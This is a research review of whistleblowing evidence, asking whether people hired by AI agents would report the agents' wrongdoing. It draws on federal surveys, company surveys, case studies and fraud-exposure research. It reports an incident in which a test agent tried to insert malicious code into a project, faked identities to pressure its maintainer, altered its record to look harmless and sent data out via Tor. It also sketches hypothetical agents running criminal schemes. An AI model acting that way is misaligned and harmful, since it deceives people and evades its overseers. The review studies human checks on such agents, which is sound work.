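# Would people who work for an AI agent report its wrongdoing? Evidence from whistleblowing research

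## What whistleblowing is, and why it matters when an AI agent hires people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools such as email, payments and hiring sites. An agent with a payment card and an account on a hiring site can pay people to do what software cannot do alone, like collecting a parcel or turning up at a meeting. Some of these jobs are trivial. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes a listing for someone to hand a man a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona.

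Krook writes about criminal law, though, and most of the paper deals with imagined crimes. In one of them, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It writes the plan and the accounts itself, then hires people on Fiverr, a freelancing site, to register a company, arrange its finances and organise the meetings. The user never wanted a crime and discovers it only weeks later. Until then, the people the agent hired are the humans best placed to see that something is wrong.

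People hired by an AI agent might be a safeguard, because they can use their own judgment, refuse the job, and tell someone about it. If so, a plan that needs ten people is riskier for the agent than one that needs none. But they might only extend the agent's reach, by driving or meeting people on its behalf without knowing or caring enough to interfere. Krook leans towards the second view, arguing that an agent with hired help gains a person's physical abilities and senses, and that a long chain of delegated tasks dilutes responsibility.

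Which expectation is more accurate depends a good deal on what people do when they come across wrongdoing in their work. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly under the name "whistleblowing".

### What counts as whistleblowing

Discussions of whistleblowing usually start from the definition in Near and Miceli's 1985 article *Organizational Dissidence*. A present or former member of an organisation blows the whistle by reporting illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the organisation's control to someone who may be able to act on the report. "Illegitimate" here means outside the organisation's authority, so an employee who merely suggests a better way of running things is not blowing the whistle.

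Other parts of the definition exclude people who might seem to qualify. In *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, a review of research methods, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) point out that an investigative journalist is typically not a whistleblower, because the journalist never belonged to the organisation. An employee who tells only friends and family is not one either, because friends and family cannot put the matter right.

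People can report wrongdoing internally, to a manager or a company hotline, or externally, to a regulator, the police or the press. Near and Miceli count both as whistleblowing, but *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) counts only external reports that the person had no duty to make. Any figure for how many people blow the whistle depends on the definition, because a survey that includes internal reports will find more whistleblowers than one that counts only external reports.

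A recruited human, meaning a person whom an AI agent hires or persuades to carry out part of its task, may not belong to any organisation at all. Near and Miceli's longer description of the whistleblower helps a little, since it covers people whose actions the organisation controls as well as its members. Fischer and Gollwitzer mention two other proposals. One requires only privileged access to an organisation's information, so consultants and service contractors qualify. The other requires the person to identify with the group, which a freelancer on a half-hour errand probably would not. The access-based proposal seems the most useful here, since the reason to consider recruited humans as a check is that they may see something outsiders cannot.

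The line between internal and external reports also shifts. The agent is the nearest thing a recruited human has to a manager, but reporting wrongdoing to the agent responsible for it would do little good. The person who started the agent would be a better choice. In Krook's pyramid scheme, that user would presumably have shut everything down at the first message from a worker, if the worker had known who the user was. The next options are the hiring site, which can take a job down, and then the police.

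The reporting rate is the share of people who saw wrongdoing and then reported it. It is hard to interpret without knowing who counts as a witness and what counts as a report. Suppose 100 people each do a small piece of a harmful plan, ten of them work out the plan's purpose, and four of those ten call the police. The reporting rate is 40%, even though 96 of the 100 workers told nobody.

### Why refusing is different from reporting

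Refusal means declining to take part in wrongdoing, and it need not involve telling anyone. Near and Miceli use the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for dissidents' choices, "exit" for leaving and "voice" for speaking up. Exit can hurt an employer with a small staff, but it is less of a threat to an agent on a hiring site. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings on RentAHuman, a marketplace where software hires people by the task, and found a median of 29 applications per listing. If nine in ten applicants would walk away once they understood the job, a pool of 29 would still contain at least one willing person about 95% of the time.

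A small example makes the difference between the two responses clearer. Say an agent approaches people one at a time about a harmful job. Of every ten, one accepts and keeps quiet, one refuses and reports it, and eight refuse and say nothing. The agent keeps asking until somebody either accepts or reports. The chance that a report comes first is the share who report divided by the share who report or accept:

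0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 50%

The eight people who quietly refuse slow the agent down, but the chance would still be 50% without them. If one of the eight reported instead, it would rise to 0.2 / 0.3, or about 67%. The example assumes that people decide independently, that the agent never runs out of candidates, and that a report reaches someone who acts on it in time, but all of these assumptions can fail in practice.

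Refusal does stop a plan when the person refusing controls something the agent cannot get elsewhere. *Incident Report* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a real case. In July 2026, AISI was running a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. After a public challenge to the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity.

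The maintainer's refusal kept the code out, which counts in favour of human judgment as a check. But the alarm came from AISI's security team, which noticed data leaving the institute's systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. This was on 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned behaviour began, and the institute stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. The maintainer was also a gatekeeper with a reputation for carefulness to protect, and the agent had not offered to pay. A person whom an agent pays to buy a backpack isn't in that position, and if they refuse, the agent can pay someone else.

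### Six steps from an event to a report

Between seeing something and reporting it, a person has to get through several steps:

1. They notice the event.
2. They judge it to be wrong.
3. They feel responsible for doing something about it.
4. They expect a report to work.
5. They accept what reporting may cost them.
6. They know whom to tell.

The list draws on two models from 1985. Near and Miceli held that witnesses first decide whether an activity is wrongful, and then report it only if it seems serious, they know where to report it, and they believe that reporting will help and that nothing else would. The decision also depends on personal circumstances, such as whether they have other sources of income and what they are likely to lose by reporting. The other model, by Dozier and Miceli, adapts work by the psychologists Latané and Darley on why people do or do not help others. Fischer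 and colleagues describe its six phases, from becoming aware of the wrongdoing, through taking personal responsibility, to weighing the benefits of reporting against the drawbacks.

Someone who fails at any one of the six steps won't report, so most people may stay silent even when each step looks easy. If four in five people got through each step, and the steps were independent, only about 26% of the people near the wrongdoing would report it (0.8^6). If only one in ten got through one of the steps, and four in five still got through each of the others, the figure would fall to about 3%.

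The steps are better treated as a list of conditions than as a fixed sequence, because people do not always take them in order. In later versions of Dozier and Miceli's model, a person can skip ahead or go back. Fischer and colleagues give the example of an employee who accepts responsibility, cannot think of any way to fix the problem, and then decides that it was never their responsibility. Someone else might weigh the downsides of reporting before deciding whether to look for more evidence.

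Noticing wrongdoing is probably the hardest step for a recruited human. Krook imagines an agent that splits a terrorist attack into errands: one person buys fertiliser, while others buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a big sporting event will take place, or buy tickets to it. Every errand is legal. Criminal law calls a worker who does such a job in ignorance an "innocent agent" and treats the guilt as belonging to whoever arranged it. Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers on RentAHuman see a task's description but not its purpose. They also cannot reliably tell whether a human or software is hiring them. An ordinary employee who spends years among the same colleagues and accounts has a better chance of working out what is going on.

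Even a worker who notices something odd may have no grounds for calling it wrong. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, surveyed nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that witnesses were more likely to report when they had convincing evidence and when the wrongdoing was serious. Fischer and colleagues would merge noticing and judging into one step, because people usually make moral judgments fast and by intuition. That seems right for an employee who watches a colleague pocket cash, but it fits less well when someone has split the job into pieces, since a courier can notice a strange delivery address and still have nothing to report.

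Responsibility depends partly on a person's role. Near and Miceli note that some people, such as internal auditors, have a duty to report what they find, even if colleagues press them to stay silent. A freelancer's contract for a one-off job includes no such duty. An AI agent may also hire many freelancers, and each may feel less obliged to speak up because another could. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

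When asked, people seem to care more about whether a report will work than about whether they will suffer for it. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents chose effectiveness as one of the two things that would most motivate them to report, while about 40% chose protection from retaliation (harm done to someone because they reported). In related studies, willingness to complain again was associated with a perceived change in managers' attitudes, but not with retaliation. Near and Miceli tentatively suggest that people may need to hope they can make a difference before they will act. A person hired by an AI agent could well lack that hope, because the employer may be an account name with no office, and a new account may replace it the next day.

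The risks of reporting seem different for someone recruited by an AI agent, and it is hard to say whether they are lower overall. The worker has no career or promotion to lose with this employer, only a fee. But a worker who reports after doing part of the job may be admitting to a part in a crime. Krook argues that such a worker's liability depends on what they knew, and that a "don't ask questions" attitude could itself count as guilty knowledge. Someone who works out the plan halfway through therefore has a reason to stop, and perhaps also a reason to hide what they know.

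Employees often have a manager, a hotline or a regulator they know how to contact. Near and Miceli list knowing the complaint channels among the things that make people more likely to report. Someone hired by an AI agent has the police and perhaps a contact form on the hiring site. A worker paid by a stranger to photograph a building may find it awkward to report to either that the stranger might be software and might be planning something harmful.

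### Why the evidence is indirect

All of this extrapolates from employees to people in a rather different position. Krook calls the hiring of humans by AI agents under-researched, and no study appears to have measured how often people who work for an AI agent report its wrongdoing. The available evidence comes from research on employees with human bosses, bystanders, laboratory volunteers, and people who take orders from an AI system or give orders to one, and from a few real cases.

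Fischer and Gollwitzer distinguish studies that observe or ask about actual reporting from studies that describe a situation and ask people whether they would report it. They want researchers to treat the intention and the act separately, and they cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) which found that the two do not necessarily have the same predictors. So if a survey asked a thousand freelancers whether they would report an AI employer for a crime, and most said yes, that would still be weak evidence that they would do it.

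## How often employees report what they see: surveys of US federal workers and of companies

Much of the evidence on reporting at work comes from surveys that ask employees whether they saw wrongdoing in the past year and, if so, what they did about it. In some surveys 30% of witnesses reported what they saw, and in another 72% did. Much of the difference seems to come from the wording of the questions, so the figures need careful interpretation before anyone uses them to guess what a person recruited by an AI agent would do.

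### Four surveys of federal employees

The most detailed series of surveys starts with the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981). The Board is an independent federal agency that hears appeals from government employees and studies the civil service. In 1978 Congress had made it illegal to punish federal employees for disclosing fraud, waste and similar wrongdoing, and the Board wanted to know whether employees were reporting what they saw. In December 1980 it sent questionnaires to the homes of about 13,000 randomly selected employees in 15 departments and agencies, and about 8,600 replied. Of those who replied, 45% had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the previous 12 months, and 70% of those witnesses had not reported it.

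The Board ran further surveys in 1983, 1992 and 2010, and published the results in *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984), *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) and *Blowing the Whistle* (2011).

| Survey | Who received it | Response rate | Saw wrongdoing in the past year | Share of witnesses who reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | About 13,000 employees of 15 agencies | 66% | 45% | 30% |
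| 1983 | 7,563 employees across the executive branch | 65% | 23% | 30% |
| 1992 | 20,851 employees across the executive branch | 64% | 17.7% | 50% |
| 2010 | 71,970 employees of 24 departments and agencies | 58% | 11.1% | 65%, counting those who told only family, friends or co-workers |

The share of employees who saw wrongdoing fell steeply, but the first part of the fall is hard to interpret because the survey question changed. In 1980 the Board showed people a list of ten kinds of wrongdoing, such as stealing federal funds or buying unnecessary goods, and asked whether they had seen any of them. In 1983 it asked a single yes-or-no question about "illegal or wasteful activities" and gave the list only to those who answered yes. A list can remind people of things they had forgotten or had never thought of as wrongdoing. In the 14 agencies surveyed both times, the share who had seen something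 dropped from 45% to 25%. The Board accepted that the new wording probably had some influence but doubted that it could explain so large a change. The question stayed the same after 1983, so wording cannot explain the later decline from 23% to 11.1%.

The rise in reporting, from 30% in 1983 to 50% in 1992, has a similar problem, because the Board changed the question. The Board attributed the rise partly to a stronger whistleblower law of 1989 and partly to agency programmes that encouraged employees to point out problems, but some of it may come from the new wording. In 1983 the Board asked, "Did you report the activity to any individual or group?", and added that talking to family or mentioning the matter informally to co-workers did not count. In 1992 it asked people to tick everyone they had told, from a list that included their immediate supervisor. Someone who had complained informally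 to a supervisor might well have answered "no" in 1983 and ticked "immediate supervisor" in 1992.

All four surveys also depend on people's own accounts. The Board did not check whether the wrongdoing had happened or whether employees had reported it, and in 1981 it warned of misperceived events and "self-serving recollections". In each survey, more than a third of the people it wrote to did not reply. For the 1980 survey, the Board compared early replies with the full set, found no important differences, and inferred that people who never replied were probably much like those who did. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who saw a theft and kept quiet has an obvious reason not to answer a questionnaire about it.

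The surveys also leave out people who only suspected wrongdoing, which limits how well the results apply to humans recruited by an AI agent. To count as a witness, an employee must have personally observed the activity or obtained direct evidence of it, and the Board told people not to answer yes because of a rumour. The reporting rates therefore describe people who had already noticed the activity and judged it to be wrong, the two steps at which a recruited human is most likely to fail.

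### Whom the witnesses told

The Board's 1993 and 2011 reports give different figures for 1992, almost entirely because only the later one counts people who told just relatives, friends or co-workers. According to the 1993 report, half of the witnesses reported what they saw. The Board left those people out because the listeners generally could not do anything about the problem, but a footnote gives the figure as 62% with them included. In the 2011 report, 40% of the same witnesses told nobody, which implies that 60% told somebody.

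The lower figure is the right one under Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing. The Board did not publish a comparable figure for 2010. If the same 12 percentage points of witnesses had told only family, friends or co-workers, the 2010 reporting rate would be about 53%, almost the same as in 1992. The Board similarly concluded that employees were complaining less to people as powerless as themselves, but were about as willing as before to take action that could change something.

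| Whom witnesses told (they could choose several) | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39.8% | 35.0% |
| A co-worker | 37.1% | 35.9% |
| Their immediate supervisor | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| A family member or friend | 26.6% | 20.5% |
| A higher-level supervisor | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| A higher-level agency official | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| A union representative | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| The agency's inspector general | 5.6% | 5.1% |
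| Congress | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Law enforcement | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| The Office of Special Counsel | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| The Government Accountability Office | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| The news media | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| An outside advocacy group | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Someone else | 3.8% | 8.8% |

Most reports went to a boss. About one witness in 20 told an inspector general, whose office investigates fraud and waste inside an agency. In 2010, at most about 6% of witnesses told anyone clearly outside the agency (Congress, law enforcement, the Office of Special Counsel, the Government Accountability Office, the media or advocacy groups). That figure is the sum of the shares for each recipient, so it counts people who told more than one of them more than once.

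These findings weaken the case that people recruited by an AI agent would act as a check on it, because nearly all the reporting in these surveys went through supervisors and others whom a freelancer doesn't have. But the 1.5% who went to law enforcement is not a reliable forecast of what freelancers would do, since federal employees had a supervisor nearby and usually reported to them instead. Some might have called the police if they had had nobody else to tell, but the surveys cannot show how many.

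Many federal employees did not know where to report wrongdoing, even though they worked in a large bureaucracy. In 1980, only 47% of the employees surveyed said they would know where to report illegal or wasteful activity, and 23% had never heard of their own agency's inspector general. In 1992, 14% of the witnesses who stayed silent said one reason was that they did not know whom to tell.

### What they saw, and who reported it

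When the Board asked witnesses for the most serious wrongdoing they had seen, the most common answer was waste caused by a badly managed programme, which 35% chose in 1992 and 39% in 2010. The Board pointed out that two people can disagree about whether the same programme is wasting money. In 1992, 70% of those who complained of bad management were describing something outside their own workgroup, where they may not have known the reasons for a decision.

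The reporting rate depended heavily on the kind of wrongdoing. These are the 1992 figures for the share of witnesses who reported:

| Most serious wrongdoing seen | Reported it |
|---|---|
| Tolerating a danger to public health or safety | 78% |
| Accepting bribes or kickbacks | 78% |
| Other serious violation of law or regulation | 59% |
| Ineligible people receiving funds, goods or services | 56% |
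| Stealing federal funds | 53% |
| Waste caused by a badly managed programme | 52% |
| Unfair advantage for a contractor or vendor | 46% |
| Waste caused by unnecessary or deficient goods or services | 41% |
| Stealing federal property | 37% |
| Using an official position for personal benefit | 35% |

Only about five people, 0.2% of the roughly 2,400 witnesses, named bribery, so the figure for it is close to worthless. The figure for health and safety is based on about 115 people and deserves more weight. It is also the most encouraging figure in the federal surveys for the idea of humans as a safeguard, because the AI plans that people worry about most would endanger lives. The 1992 survey suggests that a recruited human who realized a plan could kill someone would be more likely than not to report it.

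Some employees were much more likely to report than others. In 1983, 34% of male witnesses reported, compared with 22% of female witnesses. The rate was 18% among those in their twenties and 40% among those in their fifties. It was 43% in medical and health jobs and 20% in accounting and economics, perhaps because medical workers are more likely to see wrongdoing that endangers lives. Employees in the lowest pay grades reported least. The Board did not find this surprising, since managers and supervisors learn of more problems through their work and are under more pressure to point them out.

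Length of service offers a rough test of whether fear of losing a job keeps people quiet. Among witnesses with 30 or more years in government, many of whom could retire, 42% reported what they saw, while no group with less service exceeded 31%. The Board suggested that people who no longer depend on their job have less to fear. A freelancer who can walk away from an AI agent's task is in a somewhat similar position, so this is some reason to expect recruited humans to report. The evidence is weak, though, because employees with 30 years of service probably also hold senior posts, and people over 60, who should be the least afraid, reported less often than those in their fifties.

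The workplace also made a difference. In 1980, the reporting rate ranged from 22% in one agency to 51% in another, although the same law covered all of them.

### Why the others kept quiet

In 1992 the Board asked silent witnesses for their reasons, and let them choose as many as they liked. Most of them, 59%, did not think anything would be done to correct the problem. Fear of retaliation at work came second, at 33%. A further set of answers expressed similar worries: 28% thought that reporting was too great a risk for them, and 20% were afraid that their identity would come out. Other reasons were less common:

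- 15% did not have enough evidence.
- 12% said that somebody had already reported the activity.
- 10% did not want to get co-workers or supervisors in trouble.
- 6% did not think the activity was serious enough.

The Board also offered "nothing *could* be done" as a reason, and only 10% chose it. So witnesses generally believed that the problem could be solved but that the people in charge would not bother to solve it. The same belief was the leading reason for silence in the two earlier surveys, given by 53% of silent witnesses in 1980 and 61% in 1983. A person working for an AI agent might instead believe that the police would be willing to act but unable to.

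It is less clear that a sense of futility matters more than fear. In its 2011 report the Board concluded that employees care more about whether the agency will act than about what will happen to them. One of its charts seems to support this. It shows how many people in 2010 thought various considerations would be important in encouraging them to report:

- The activity might endanger people's lives: 97%
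- It was serious in terms of cost to the government: 92%
- Something would be done to correct it: 90%
- It was a serious ethical violation, though the cost was small: 82%
- Their identity would stay confidential: 80%
- The wrongdoers would face punishment: 71%
- They would have protection from any reprisal: 62%
- Management would recognise them for a good deed: 34%
- They could receive a cash award: 16%

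But the 62% for protection from reprisal looks like a misprint. In the appendix, the answers for this item add up to only 77%, with 2.5% of people choosing "somewhat important". If that figure should have been about 25%, the answers would add up to 100% and the total in the chart would be about 85%, fairly close to the total for the prospect of something being done. The shares of people who chose "very important" are nearly equal for the two items: 59% for protection and 57% for something being done in 2010, and 69% for both in 1992.

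Another question in the 2010 survey fits the Board's conclusion better. It asked which of 21 concerns would affect a decision to report to at least some extent. The belief that nothing would be done would affect 54% of respondents, and worry about suspension, demotion or dismissal would affect 37%. This comparison slightly understates fear, because the Board split it into many smaller worries, such as appraisals, promotions, awards and training, and a person might have chosen any one of them. Near and Miceli concluded from older surveys that people care more about whether a report will work than about whether they will suffer for it. That still seems likely to be right, but the gap is probably smaller than those surveys suggest.

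The reasons people give afterwards for staying silent may also be unreliable. "Nobody would have done anything" is a more comfortable explanation than "I was scared", and some people presumably chose it for that reason.

In the 2010 survey, the most common concern, ahead of futility and fear, was whether employees had enough proof (74%), and 58% would worry about whether the event was serious enough. The law requires federal employees to have only a reasonable belief, but they evidently feel they should have proof. A person recruited by an AI agent would usually have less proof than a civil servant with access to the files.

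Fewer employees would worry about loyalty. 32% would worry about seeming disloyal and 33% about getting someone in trouble, although 41% would worry about their relationships with co-workers. These ties would presumably be weaker for someone who had worked for an AI agent for only an afternoon, which should make reporting easier in this respect. Employees seem to need little persuading that reporting is right. In 1980, federal employees overwhelmingly agreed that people should report fraud, waste and mismanagement, yet 70% of witnesses in the same survey had not reported what they saw.

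### How many reporters suffered retaliation

The Board asked people who had reported something and been identified whether management had retaliated against them or threatened to. About 20% said yes in 1980, 24% in 1983, about 37% in 1992 and about 36% in 2010.

These percentages leave out people who stayed anonymous, on the assumption that nothing happened to them. The share of people who told someone and were identified as the source fell from 53% in 1992 to 43% in 2010. Counting the anonymous reporters, the share who suffered retaliation or threats would be about 20% in 1992 and 15% in 2010 (0.425 × 0.362). So the risk to a typical reporter seems to have fallen a little, even though the risk to an identified reporter did not.

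The surveys reached only current government employees, so they missed anyone who reported wrongdoing, lost their job and never returned to government. The Board noticed this when some employees in 2010 claimed that management had fired them for reporting, which was possible only if they had been reinstated or found another government job. The worst outcomes, such as being fired, are therefore probably more common than the surveys indicate.

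Most retaliation took milder forms. In 1992, 49% of those who experienced any said that co-workers or managers shunned them, 47% that they got a poor performance appraisal, and 47% that they faced verbal harassment or intimidation. Of the people who took action against the retaliation, 45% said that it got them into more trouble, 44% that it made no difference, and 9% that management withdrew the reprisal. Very few of these punishments would work on a freelancer. An AI agent could not get a freelancer's colleagues to shun them, but on a site where clients rate workers it could leave a bad review, which is roughly equivalent to a poor appraisal.

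Retaliation is also far from usual. In 2010, 44% of employees who reported wrongdoing and whose identity became known said nothing had happened to them. Only 7% said management had given them any credit. People who became publicly known as whistleblowers often fared much worse, but they are an unusual group.

Legal protection has an uncertain effect on the decision to report. In 1992, employees who believed their rights would help them if someone retaliated were no more likely to have reported than employees who didn't. The exception was employees who had some confidence in their rights and also knew a lot about them. This knowledge may encourage people to report, or people may look up their rights once they have decided to report.

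### What employees say they would do

The Board also asked all respondents, whether or not they had seen wrongdoing, how likely they would be to blow the whistle on various people. In 1992, excluding those who couldn't say, 69% were somewhat or very likely to report their immediate supervisor, 76% a co-worker in their own group, and 92% a contractor or vendor. Of the employees who had seen wrongdoing in the past year, 50% had reported it.

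The comparison is imperfect because different groups answered the two questions, and people who imagine wrongdoing may picture something more blatant than the badly run programme that a typical witness saw. But the gap is in the expected direction, and laboratory experiments, which can hold the wrongdoing constant, have found a larger one.

The order of the wrongdoers may be more informative than the percentages. People were more willing to report wrongdoers who were more distant from them, with a large gap of 23 points between a supervisor and a contractor. An AI agent gives orders like a supervisor but is a stranger like a contractor. If people hesitate to report a supervisor because the supervisor has power over their career, or because they have worked together for years, then an AI agent should be one of the easier employers to report. If they hesitate out of deference to whoever gives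 the instructions, they would be reluctant to report the agent too.

### Surveys of companies

Company surveys produce higher figures on at least some questions. For *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an organisation that promotes corporate ethics programmes, surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries online between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 65% of employees had seen misconduct in the past year, 72% of those had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it had experienced retaliation. The figures for misconduct and reporting were the highest the Initiative had recorded, and the figure for retaliation matched its previous peak.

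Ethisphere's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025) is less encouraging about reporting. Ethisphere measures corporate culture and publishes an annual list of the "World's Most Ethical Companies". Drawing on more than 1.2 million responses from employees of 98 companies, the report found that half of those who witnessed misconduct did not report it. Many of them feared retaliation, worried about harming relationships or doubted that speaking up would lead to meaningful change, even though employees generally trusted their companies to take concerns seriously and investigate them. Federal employees gave much the same reasons in 1992.

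In one survey 72% of witnesses reported what they saw, while in Ethisphere's about 50% did. Differences in who took part are unlikely to explain this gap, because companies that let Ethisphere question their staff probably care more about ethics than most, which should make their reporting rate higher rather than lower.

The more likely explanation is in how the surveys count. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative asked about 26 specific types of misconduct and grouped the answers together. A long list turns more people into witnesses, just as the Board's list of ten seems to have done in 1980. It also gives each witness more chances to be a reporter. Suppose that an employee has seen three kinds of misconduct and reports each one with a probability of 35%. The chance that they report at least one of them is:

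1 − 0.65³ ≈ 73%

A survey that counted anyone who made at least one report as a reporter would give a reporting rate of 73% for such employees, even though about two-thirds of the misconduct went unreported. The federal surveys avoid this problem because, from 1983 onwards, the Board asked each witness only about the most serious activity they had seen.

The figures for retaliation differ for a similar reason. The Initiative's 46% is a share of everyone who reported, including people who suffered retaliation after only some of their reports. The Board's 36% for 2010 is a share of only the reporters whose identity became known. As a share of everyone who reported, the Board's figure is closer to 15%, about a third of the Initiative's. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in retaliation, since the surveys covered different countries and employers 12 years apart, but people who make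 several reports also have more chances to face retaliation.

The sponsors have interests of their own. Corporations, foundations and individuals fund the Initiative's research, and its report recommends the kind of ethics programme that the Initiative exists to promote. Ethisphere argues that companies with strong ethics outperform others on the stock market. Both organisations benefit if executives believe that misconduct is a serious problem and that a better programme would help. That doesn't make their numbers wrong or obviously push the reporting rate in one direction, since a low rate is a reason to buy help and a high one suggests that the help works. The Board has less at stake commercially, and it published its full questions and breakdowns, so readers can spot a likely misprint in them. The federal figures of 30% to 50% are probably the better guide to the share of witnesses who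 report a particular act to someone who could do something about it.

Of the companies whose programmes Ethisphere examined, 99% had a web-based reporting tool and 95% had a hotline run by an outside firm. Employees mostly went to a person instead, most often their immediate manager, human resources, their manager's manager or the ethics team. Employees whose managers talked with them frequently about ethics were also 30 percentage points more likely to report misconduct. A site where software hires people may therefore need more than a web form if it wants workers to report suspicious jobs.

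### The chance that somebody reports

A reporting rate is the share of witnesses who report, but a single report may be enough to stop a harmful plan. The Board noted that several of its respondents might have seen the same activity. If five people witness a theft and one reports it, the reporting rate is only 20%, even though the theft was reported.

Even the lower reporting rates make a human check look more promising when several people witness the same wrongdoing. If five witnesses decide independently and each has a 30% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If each has a 50% chance, it is about 97%. Splitting a plan among many people would then be risky for an AI agent, provided that each person saw enough to count as a witness.

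The calculation assumes that witnesses decide independently, but the surveys suggest they don't. In 1992, 12% of witnesses who stayed silent gave as a reason that somebody had already reported the activity, in which case their silence did no harm if they were right. In 2010, 34% of all employees said that believing someone else had already reported would affect their own decision. A theft goes unreported if every witness stays silent because they believe another has reported it.

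## Thirty public whistleblowers: what they knew, what it cost and what the law protects

Surveys cover many witnesses but reveal little about each one. Public whistleblowers are fewer and less typical, but journalists have often interviewed them at length, so researchers can find out how much they knew, whom they told first and what happened to them afterwards. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 such people, in cases from 1978 to 2020, to help governments design an office that would receive reports about AI companies.

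### How Beri and Baker studied the cases

They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. They used Wikipedia only for names. Beri read interviews, news reports and academic articles, usually for 90 to 180 minutes per case, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report. They counted a case as unknown where the sources were unclear, so many of the results are ranges. For example, the figure of 57–67% for retaliation means that 17 of the 30 people suffered it and three others may have.

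| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Knew the general scope of the wrongdoing | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Were complicit in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
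| Benefited in their career | 17–30% |

The figure for moral motives is probably the least reliable, because whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing accounts from several sides. They also found that moral motives were usually mixed with others, and they could identify only two people (7%) who clearly had no other motive. Few people would have time to develop a grudge against an AI agent that hired them for an afternoon, unless it failed to pay them.

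### What they knew and whom they told

Nearly all of the 30 understood the wrongdoing. In a fraud, for example, they knew roughly how it worked, though they might not have known how much money was involved. Most were well placed to find out, since about 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. They also had time to do so, because the wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases. Where its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years.

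A person hired by an AI agent to collect a parcel has neither advantage. At least two-thirds of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. That is fast for an employee but could be far too late to stop a plan made up of errands. The published results do not show how many reported within days.

Half of the 30 first reported internally and half externally. By their last report, at least 83% had gone to someone outside, such as a regulator or a journalist. Beri and Baker note that a larger study of British whistleblowers found a similar shift towards external reporting. People tend to go outside after the organisation has ignored or punished them, so an external report is often the last step in a long process. Someone recruited by an AI agent would usually have to start with that step.

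### Why the cases can't explain who speaks up

Everyone in the sample spoke out, so a researcher who wanted to learn what makes people report would have to compare them with people who saw similar things and said nothing. Suppose that 100 people witness wrongdoing and 30 report it, and that 26 of those 30 (87%) have moral objections. If 61 of the 70 silent witnesses (also 87%) have the same objections, then moral objections do not explain who reported. This is plausible, since many federal employees in 1980 approved of reporting and still kept quiet. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who kept quiet, but it was too sparse and imprecise to release.

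The same problem applies to how much the 30 knew. Someone who can describe a whole fraud is more likely to cause a scandal, and so to appear on a list, than someone who reports a vague suspicion. The sample therefore cannot show that people need to understand a plan before they report it.

Fame also distorts some of the other results, because an employee whose manager thanks them and fixes the problem does not end up on a list of notable whistleblowers. External reports and retaliation therefore look more common than they are, and anonymity looks rarer. In the federal survey of 2010, about 36% of identified reporters said that management had retaliated or threatened to, well below the 57–67% in this sample. The sample is also so small that, even if the lists were representative, chance alone would leave the true rate of retaliation anywhere from about 39% to 73%, counting only the 17 certain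 cases.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales started from the wrongdoing instead of the whistleblower. Their paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2010), covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits and discarded those that judges dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million. Then they read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first brought the fraud to light. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. Dyck, Morse and Zingales credit the exposure of Enron, an energy company, to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* and not to Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it.

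In 64 of the cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), financial analysts, the media, industry regulators and auditors each exposed between 10% and 15%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, exposed 7%.

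So at least 90% of the famous whistleblowers were insiders, but insiders exposed only about one in six of these frauds. The second figure is more relevant to whether humans are a reliable check, because it includes cases in which every insider stayed silent. Dyck and colleagues point out that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. If five employees knew about each fraud, and decided independently, then each had only about a 4% chance of being the one to expose it:

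1 − 0.83^(1/5) ≈ 3.7%

Five is a guess, and the 4% result is probably too low for other reasons. Someone else may have exposed a fraud before any employee was ready to, or an employee may have secretly tipped off the journalist who got the credit. The sample also leaves out frauds that an internal report stopped early. Still, 4% is close to the share of federal witnesses in 2010 who told anyone clearly outside their agency, which was at most about 6%.

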